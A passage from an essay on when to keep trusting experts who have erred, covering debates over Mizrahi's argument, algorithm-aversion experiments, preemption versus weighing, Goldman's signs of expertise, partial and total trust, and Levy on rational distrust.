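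Seidel's other main objection is that the argument undermines itself. Mizrahi did not run the studies, so he has to believe the researchers who did. He also cites two chemists' 1989 claim that cold fusion works as an expert opinion that turned out to be false. He knows this because other experts could not reproduce the result. Mizrahi replies that he trusts researchers only to follow proper procedures, which he calls professional trust, and does not rely on their judgement. Botting (2018), in *Two Types of Argument from Position to Know*, finds this defence fragile, because if an expert's procedures are reliable, an opinion based on them should be too.

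Hinton (2015), in *Mizrahi and Seidel*, gives a better defence of Mizrahi. People who are good at running studies can show that forecasters are often wrong, and we can consistently trust those researchers more than the forecasters. But this defence works only if Mizrahi narrows his claim to forecasts by people with a reputation for expertise. Hinton thinks the evidence supports that narrower claim but finds it much less interesting.

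### Botting and the watch

Botting objects to the first premise. If an expert says something is probably true, the listener has a reason to think it probably true, and goes wrong only by becoming surer than the expert. Botting calls this doubt-preservation. Even the watch that is right 55% of the time would justify a bet at equal odds on the time it shows.

Mizrahi replies that Botting has confused how strongly someone believes a claim with how strongly the evidence supports it. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an expert's "60% likely" can be good evidence that the probability is about 60% without being good evidence that the event will happen. The problem with doubt-preservation is instead that experts can understate their doubt. Tetlock's experts gave numerical probabilities that were too confident, so listeners sometimes need to add doubt of their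 own. In the invented example above, a listener who copied the expert's 60% would be 15 points too confident.

The watch is also a poor analogy for guessing. A twelve-hour dial can show 720 different minutes, so a watch that showed the correct minute 55% of the time would be right nearly 400 times as often as a random guess. People would still reject it because almost any other watch is better.

### Comparing an expert with the alternative

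Whether to rely on an imperfect expert depends on what else is available. Suppose someone bets $10 at even odds on each of 100 yes-or-no questions. They would win $100 by following an expert who is right 55% of the time, win $200 by following a statistical rule that is right 60% of the time, and lose $100 by following a confident commentator who is right 45% of the time. A person who learns that the expert is barely better than a coin flip should therefore switch to the rule if there is one, but not to the commentator.

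Mizrahi first considers the objection that experts are the best source people have. He replies that this would not make them reliable, and he is right, because the best of several bad sources may still be bad. But a person who has to act needs to rank the sources. Mizrahi also argues that better sources exist. At Cook County Hospital in Chicago, emergency staff who followed a decision procedure correctly identified heart attacks 95% of the time, compared with 75% when they used their own judgement. This gives a hospital a strong reason to adopt the procedure, but it gives a patient with chest pain only a weak reason to stay at home, because a doctor who is right 75% of the time is probably much better than the patient at identifying a heart attack. The procedure also came from medical research, so preferring it means relying on experts in another way.

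The right comparison also depends on who would use the forecast. Seidel suggested that a football coach would predict matches better than a coin. Hinton replied that a coin is the wrong comparison and looked up the record of Mark Lawrenson, a football pundit who made weekly predictions for the BBC against celebrity guests. In the 2014/2015 season, Lawrenson won 17 of these contests, lost 17 and drew four. A fan had little to gain from his predictions. Someone who had never watched a match could reasonably have followed either Lawrenson or the guest, since both knew which teams were doing well.

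Tetlock's results lead to similar advice. On hard political questions, an attentive newspaper reader may do about as well as a specialist, and a forecast of no change may do better than both. In new situations, with no past rate to extrapolate, a specialist may still be the best source. None of these comparisons is a reason to believe the specialists' loudest critics.

### Abandoning a better forecaster after seeing it err

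*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often stop using a statistical model once they have seen it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than a human forecaster. In five experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do or ranked American states by their number of airline passengers. They then chose whether a statistical model or a human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. Before choosing, some had seen the model's forecasts and the outcomes, some had seen the human's, some had seen both, and some had seen neither.

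The model was more accurate than the humans, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. Seeing mistakes reduced people's confidence in the model much more than in the human. Participants tended to think that a person, unlike a model, could learn from mistakes and spot unusual cases.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model if they had expected it to be nearly perfect. It was not reasonable to choose the human instead, because the human made larger errors on the same task. Participants judged the model against an absolute standard when they should have compared it with the human, and their choice cost them money. However, the stakes were small, and few participants had experience with the tasks.

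Later experiments suggest that people distrust models mainly after seeing them err. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that laypeople who had seen no track record gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their answers less accurate. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but after a piece of bad advice, people turned away from a computer more than from a human.

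Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) offer a different explanation in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*. People care much more about the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one than about that between a bad forecast and a worse one. They may therefore prefer an erratic forecaster who is sometimes exactly right to a model that is usually close. That preference makes sense if only a perfect answer is useful, but for most decisions a smaller average error is better.

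People can become less reluctant to use a model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that participants were much more willing to use a model's forecasts of students' test scores when they could adjust them, even by only a few points.

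## Rules for deferring to experts who have been wrong

Many participants in the experiments on algorithm aversion stopped using a forecasting algorithm once they had seen it err, even though the alternative was worse. Philosophers have looked for better rules for relying on experts. They disagree mainly about how much a layperson's own judgement should count and how a layperson can recognise an expert.

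### Replacing one's own judgement or adding to it

Preemption means letting an expert's word replace all one's own reasons for or against a claim, instead of adding it to them. Linda Zagzebski defends this rule in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), modelling it on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If an engineer tells a homeowner that a crack in the wall is harmless, the homeowner should believe it for that reason alone and give no weight to how alarming the crack looks. Worsnip describes a version by Michael Huemer, who thinks ordinary people should believe the experts on disputed public questions without trying to evaluate the evidence, and suspend judgement where the experts are widely divided.

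The main argument for preemption is that people overrate their own judgement. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and a layperson's hunches are right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, then when they disagree the odds that the expert is right are 9 × (0.4 / 0.6), or 6 to 1. A layperson who weighs both opinions correctly will side with the expert and be 86% sure, only slightly less than the 90% of someone who ignores their own hunch. But a layperson who wrongly believes that their hunches are right 95% of the time will give the expert's answer only a 32% chance of being right and reject it.

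Jennifer Lackey, who thinks people should weigh an expert's word with their other evidence, objects that preemption, or replacing one's own reasons with the expert's word, fails when the expert says something absurd. If a pharmacist's instructions call for 200 tablets a day, the patient needs to be able to recognize that this is almost certainly a slip. Worsnip finds the objection weaker when nearly all the experts in a field agree, since true scientific claims can sound absurd. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) argues that neither always replacing one's own reasons nor always adding to them works as a general policy. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a narrower preemption that lets laypeople disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases.

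After an error, a follower of preemption has to decide whether the expert still counts as an authority. If so, they fully believe the expert's next statement, and if not, they give it no special weight. Under Lackey's rule, trust falls by degrees. If a layperson's hunches are right 60% of the time and errors lower their estimate of the expert's accuracy from 90% to 70%, the expert's answer still has a 61% chance of being right when the two disagree. The layperson should prefer the hunch only if the expert's accuracy falls below 60%. Errors can therefore justify trusting an expert less without justifying trusting one's own hunch instead.

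Neither rule covers everything experts say. In *What Do Experts Know?*, Fileva points out that epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020 were not experts on the economic damage or on depression among people living alone, and had no special skill in weighing these harms against infections.

### How a layperson can recognise an expert

Worsnip distinguishes two meanings of "expert". In the first, experts are the people whom society treats as authorities. Laypeople can easily find them, but some will be unreliable. In the second, experts are people with a reliable record. Believing them is safe, but a layperson can check the record only by having another way to know the answers, and then hardly needs the expert. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls the hardest cases cognitive islands, which are fields where only experts can test other experts and which have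 no link to a field that outsiders can test. Morality and the arts are likely examples. A person with poor judgement in such a field may choose bad advisers, who then reinforce that poor judgement.

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that laypeople can sometimes judge experts by their results, because they can later check some statements they couldn't assess at first. Ordinary people cannot work out whether Santa Fe, New Mexico, will have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. Anyone can also judge a car repair by whether the car now starts. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there were countless possible answers, as there were for the engineers who first tried to land a spacecraft on the moon.

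Laypeople can check for themselves whether a storm came, an army invaded or a bridge stayed up, but not whether a hair came from the defendant or a country has hidden weapons. Goldman also counts cures among the outcomes laypeople can check, but a patient's recovery is weak evidence for a treatment, because many patients recover without one. In such cases laypeople need other experts to do the checking, preferably ones who use a different method. Hair comparison had almost no independent check of this kind until DNA testing.

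Often there is no track record to check. A juror, for example, can't research the witnesses. Goldman's other signs are how the experts argue, how many of their colleagues agree with them, their credentials, and their interests. A novice who can't follow a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered. A quick and polished manner is a much poorer sign, because witnesses can rehearse it.

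The number of experts who agree can also mislead. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. If other experts copy the first, the ratio stays at 4 no matter how many there are. If a second expert agrees every time the first is right but only half the time when the first is wrong, the ratio rises to 8. If the second is equally accurate and endorses the claim independently, it rises to 16. Lackey argues that real experts nearly always check one another's work to some extent, so agreement usually adds some evidence. Fileva adds that agreement should count for less if some experts say that others have silenced them.

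On experts' interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports about new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may exist because companies fund studies of their more promising drugs. Still, a reader who knows nothing about cancer can find out who funded a report.

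Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2012) that laypeople can reliably judge whether trustworthy scientists agree. Her test case is global warming, and her criteria are credentials, honesty and responsiveness to criticism. By these criteria, what an institution does after an error matters more than the error itself. The WHO did badly in July 2020, when it answered an open letter from more than 200 scientists by repeating that nobody had demonstrated airborne spread in ordinary settings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does well because it publishes every revision. Worsnip objects that Anderson's criteria depend largely on status, so they will not persuade people who think that universities and journals reward only one point of view.

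Signs of expertise don't settle disputes between equally qualified experts. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) discusses Covid vaccination for children aged 12 to 15, which the CDC recommended and Britain's vaccine advisers advised against. Watson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement in such a case, and that letting a vocal group of non-experts break the tie would be a mistake.

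Even complete track records can mislead people who act on them too early. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists estimating how often a coin lands heads. Each tossed it once a round, interpreted the results with some error, and could see exactly how well the others had predicted past tosses. When the scientists partly adopted the views of the best performers, the group became less accurate than when they worked alone, and worse at recognising its most accurate members. Some scientists had done well early by luck, and their mistaken estimates spread before the records were long enough to expose them. Waiting 50 rounds before listening to anyone greatly improved accuracy. The model describes scientists, not the public, but short records are just as noisy for a layperson, so a few early hits or misses are a poor reason to trust or dismiss an expert.

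### Judging a source by outcomes or by agreement

Someone who cannot check outcomes may judge a source by how well its claims fit what they already believe. Von Sydow and colleagues treat this as a form of Bayesian updating, and it can badly mislead a person whose initial beliefs are wrong.

Suppose a reliable newspaper is right 90% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. A reader thinks a certain newspaper 80% likely to be reliable. The reader is also 95% sure of something false, which the newspaper correctly denies. From the reader's point of view, a reliable newspaper would deny it with a probability of only

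(0.95 × 0.10) + (0.05 × 0.90) = 0.14

and an unreliable one with a probability of 0.50. The odds that the newspaper is reliable are therefore multiplied by 0.28, and the reader's trust falls from 80% to 53%. After two more correct reports, on other subjects where the reader is just as sure and just as wrong, it falls to 24% and then 8%. Someone who learned the true outcomes would multiply the odds by 1.8 each time and end up 96% sure that the newspaper was reliable.

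The reader's arithmetic is correct. A person who really was right 95% of the time should lose trust in a newspaper that contradicted them. The first report also helps by lowering the reader's confidence in the false belief from 95% to 81%, but later reports will have less effect as trust falls. A reader who came to think that the newspaper lied so often that it was right only 30% of the time would treat a denial as confirmation and go from 95% sure to 98%.

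The remedy is to test sources on questions whose answers can be checked, or to start with better information. In earlier simulations that von Sydow and colleagues describe, isolated agents who adjusted their trust in a source according to whether it agreed with them did no better than agents whose trust never changed, and sometimes did worse. The agents who adjusted their trust did somewhat better only when they started with accurate background knowledge.

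### Partial trust

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, describe a person who takes a source's account of its evidence to be true with probability τ, and otherwise expects the evidence to arise in some other way, which may be pure noise. The person then uses a mixture:

probability of a signal = τ × (probability by the source's account) + (1 − τ) × (probability under the alternative)

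Suppose a well owner thinks there is a 50% chance that their well is contaminated, and a laboratory says its alarm sounds for 90% of contaminated wells and 10% of clean ones. If the owner trusts the laboratory completely, hearing the alarm should make them 90% sure the well is contaminated. If they instead think there is a 70% chance that the laboratory's account is right, and otherwise expect the alarm to sound at random half the time, they should expect it to sound for 78% of contaminated wells and 22% of clean ones. Hearing it should then make them only 78% sure. If past errors had lowered their trust to 40%, it should make them 66% sure.

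Trust can also fall because a message is surprising. Suppose the laboratory says that the alarm sounds for only 9% of contaminated wells and 1% of clean ones. The likelihood ratio is still 9, so a fully trusting owner would again become 90% sure. But by the laboratory's account, alarms are now so rare that noise is a better explanation for one. The owner with 70% trust becomes only 58% sure of contamination, and their trust in the laboratory drops to 19%. Noor and Yang give the example of an email in which a work acquaintance asks for money. The request is so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam.

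Partial trust is common in experiments. Noor and Yang cite a study by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as if they were not fully sure that the information worked as described. Such caution is sensible if sources sometimes mislead, but it also means that people will believe a rare and urgent warning from an honest agency less than they should.

### Total trust

An expert need not be perfectly calibrated to be worth following. Kevin Dorst, Ben Levinstein and their colleagues say that a person totally trusts an expert on a subject if, before hearing the expert's opinion, the person would rather let the expert make any decision on that subject than make it alone. This is the same as expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by any reasonable measure. *Local Trust*, a blog post about their work, gives the example of a forecaster called Alice:

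| Alice's forecast of rain | Days out of 15 | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | Always |
| 75% | 5 | 70% |
| 25% | 6 | 25% |
| 0% | 3 | Never |

It rains on 40% of days overall. Alice is slightly overconfident when she says 75%, so someone who knows her record should not adopt that figure.

Suppose a vendor earns $10 by stocking umbrellas on a rainy day and loses $27 by stocking them on a dry one. Stocking pays only if the chance of rain is above 73%, so a vendor with no forecast should never stock them and will earn nothing. If Alice decides, she will stock umbrellas whenever she says 75% or 100%. Over 15 days, the vendor will gain $10 on the day when rain is certain and lose an average total of $5.50 over the five days when she is overconfident, for a profit of $4.50. Even at stakes where her error loses money, the vendor does better by letting her decide than by having no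 forecast. A vendor who hears her forecast and corrects for her overconfidence would stock only when she is certain, and earn $10.

Preemption rules out that correction because it excludes what the vendor knows about Alice. Total trust also has limits. If it rained on only 60% of the days when she said 75%, the same policy would lose $14, and the vendor should stop letting her decide. An error therefore matters if it shows that the expert's judgement has become worse than one's own for a decision one may actually face. Trust can also be limited to one subject, so an excellent weather service deserves no special trust if it starts forecasting share prices.

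### Whether distrust can be rational

Some people distrust experts because most of the information they get is misleading. They may have heard about all of an agency's errors, from sources with reason to exaggerate, and little about the rest of its work. In *Bad Beliefs* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that people who reject expert opinion are usually reasoning well from bad evidence. Everyone has to rely on sources that seem credible, and some people are surrounded by sources that seem credible but aren't. Levy concludes that improving the information people receive will do more good than teaching them critical thinking.

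Simpson and Handfield (2025), in *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, agree about the priority but think Levy makes it too easy to count as rational. They read Levy as approving almost unquestioning belief in whoever has the marks of authority within one's own group. They imagine a follower of a clever, charismatic cult leader who predicted that the world would end on a certain date. The date passes, and the leader gives an excuse and a new date a year later. The follower may be unable to assess the leader's astronomy, but should still see that something is wrong. They also point out that somebody has to decide which sources to clean up, and that person cannot simply defer.

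Levy (2025), in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*, argues that people normally consider whether a source is competent, whether it has a motive to mislead, and whether its claim is plausible, rather than believing authorities uncritically. A belief can be rational given a person's evidence and still be false, as when patients in past centuries trusted doctors whose treatments did not work. Levy also rejects a general rule of distrusting experts who seem to be making excuses, because climate sceptics accuse scientists of this for saying "climate change" instead of "global warming". Laypeople who think they have caught experts in an error should usually assume that the mistake is their own, and should never act on their suspicion without help from other experts.

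Levy is right that a layperson's impression of an excuse is weak evidence. But the cult leader made a clear prediction with a date, and laypeople could see for themselves that it failed, just as they can check the eclipse prediction in Goldman's example. So the follower should trust the leader less without waiting for a second opinion. The climate scientists' change of name was not a failed prediction, and anyone who wants to test them can look up the records of rising temperatures.

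On the main question, Levy's view fits the newspaper example above, in which the reader considered whether each report was plausible, made no mistake in reasoning, and still came to distrust a reliable source. Distrust can therefore be rational in a polluted environment. But Levy also thinks that trying to improve people's discernment will bring very marginal gains at best. Enke's experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because a one-line hint cut people's neglect of hidden numbers by two fifths. The experiment used an artificial task with a known rule, which is very different from judging the news. Still, a person who has learned to ask how many statements an agency made has better evidence to reason from, even if the news stays the same.

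If everyone followed preemption, nobody would look for the experts' mistakes. Simpson and Handfield think a community needs some people who accept established views and others who question them. Levy agrees, but wants the questioning to come mostly from people within their own area of expertise. The dispute over airborne transmission partly supports both views. The critics were scientists, but many were physicists and engineers who studied air, and WHO's infection specialists saw them as outsiders.

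### Errors that share a cause, and errors that experts hid

The rules give different advice when an expert's errors come from one mistaken assumption, and when the expert has concealed them:

| Rule | If the errors share a cause | If the expert hid them |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Stop deferring on every subject where the cause still operates | Stop deferring until outsiders can check the record |
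| Weighing | Count the errors as roughly one | Discount claims that suit the expert |
| Goldman's signs | Give little weight to agreement among experts who share the assumption | Ignore the published record and look at interests |
| Anderson's criteria | Ask whether the experts found the cause and removed it | Treat the concealment as a failure of honesty, whatever the credentials |
| Total trust | Withdraw trust only on the subjects affected | Withdraw trust wherever the record came from the expert |

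Errors that share a cause are weaker evidence of general incompetence, but the shared cause is also a reason to expect more errors of the same kind. Analysts who assumed that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons could be wrong about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and still be good judges of how hard Iraq would be to govern. Someone using total trust could defer to them about governing Iraq but not about its weapons. Under preemption, a layperson could do this only by treating the two subjects as separate areas of authority.

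Concealment does more damage, because it removes the evidence most of these rules rely on. Suppose a laboratory reports five errors in 100 tests, and an insider who has seen half the files reveals another 15. If the other half is similar, the true number is probably about 35, seven times the laboratory's figure. Watson argues that once evidence of fraud emerges, laypeople should stop treating the expert as an authority, even if the person still seems humble, honest and open. This is a problem for people who choose experts by their manner, since a successful fraud has usually learned to appear trustworthy.

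Watson also points out that a dishonest expert may still know the subject. As with a tactical health agency, the statements most worth believing are the unwelcome ones, such as the laboratory's admission that one of its past results was wrong.
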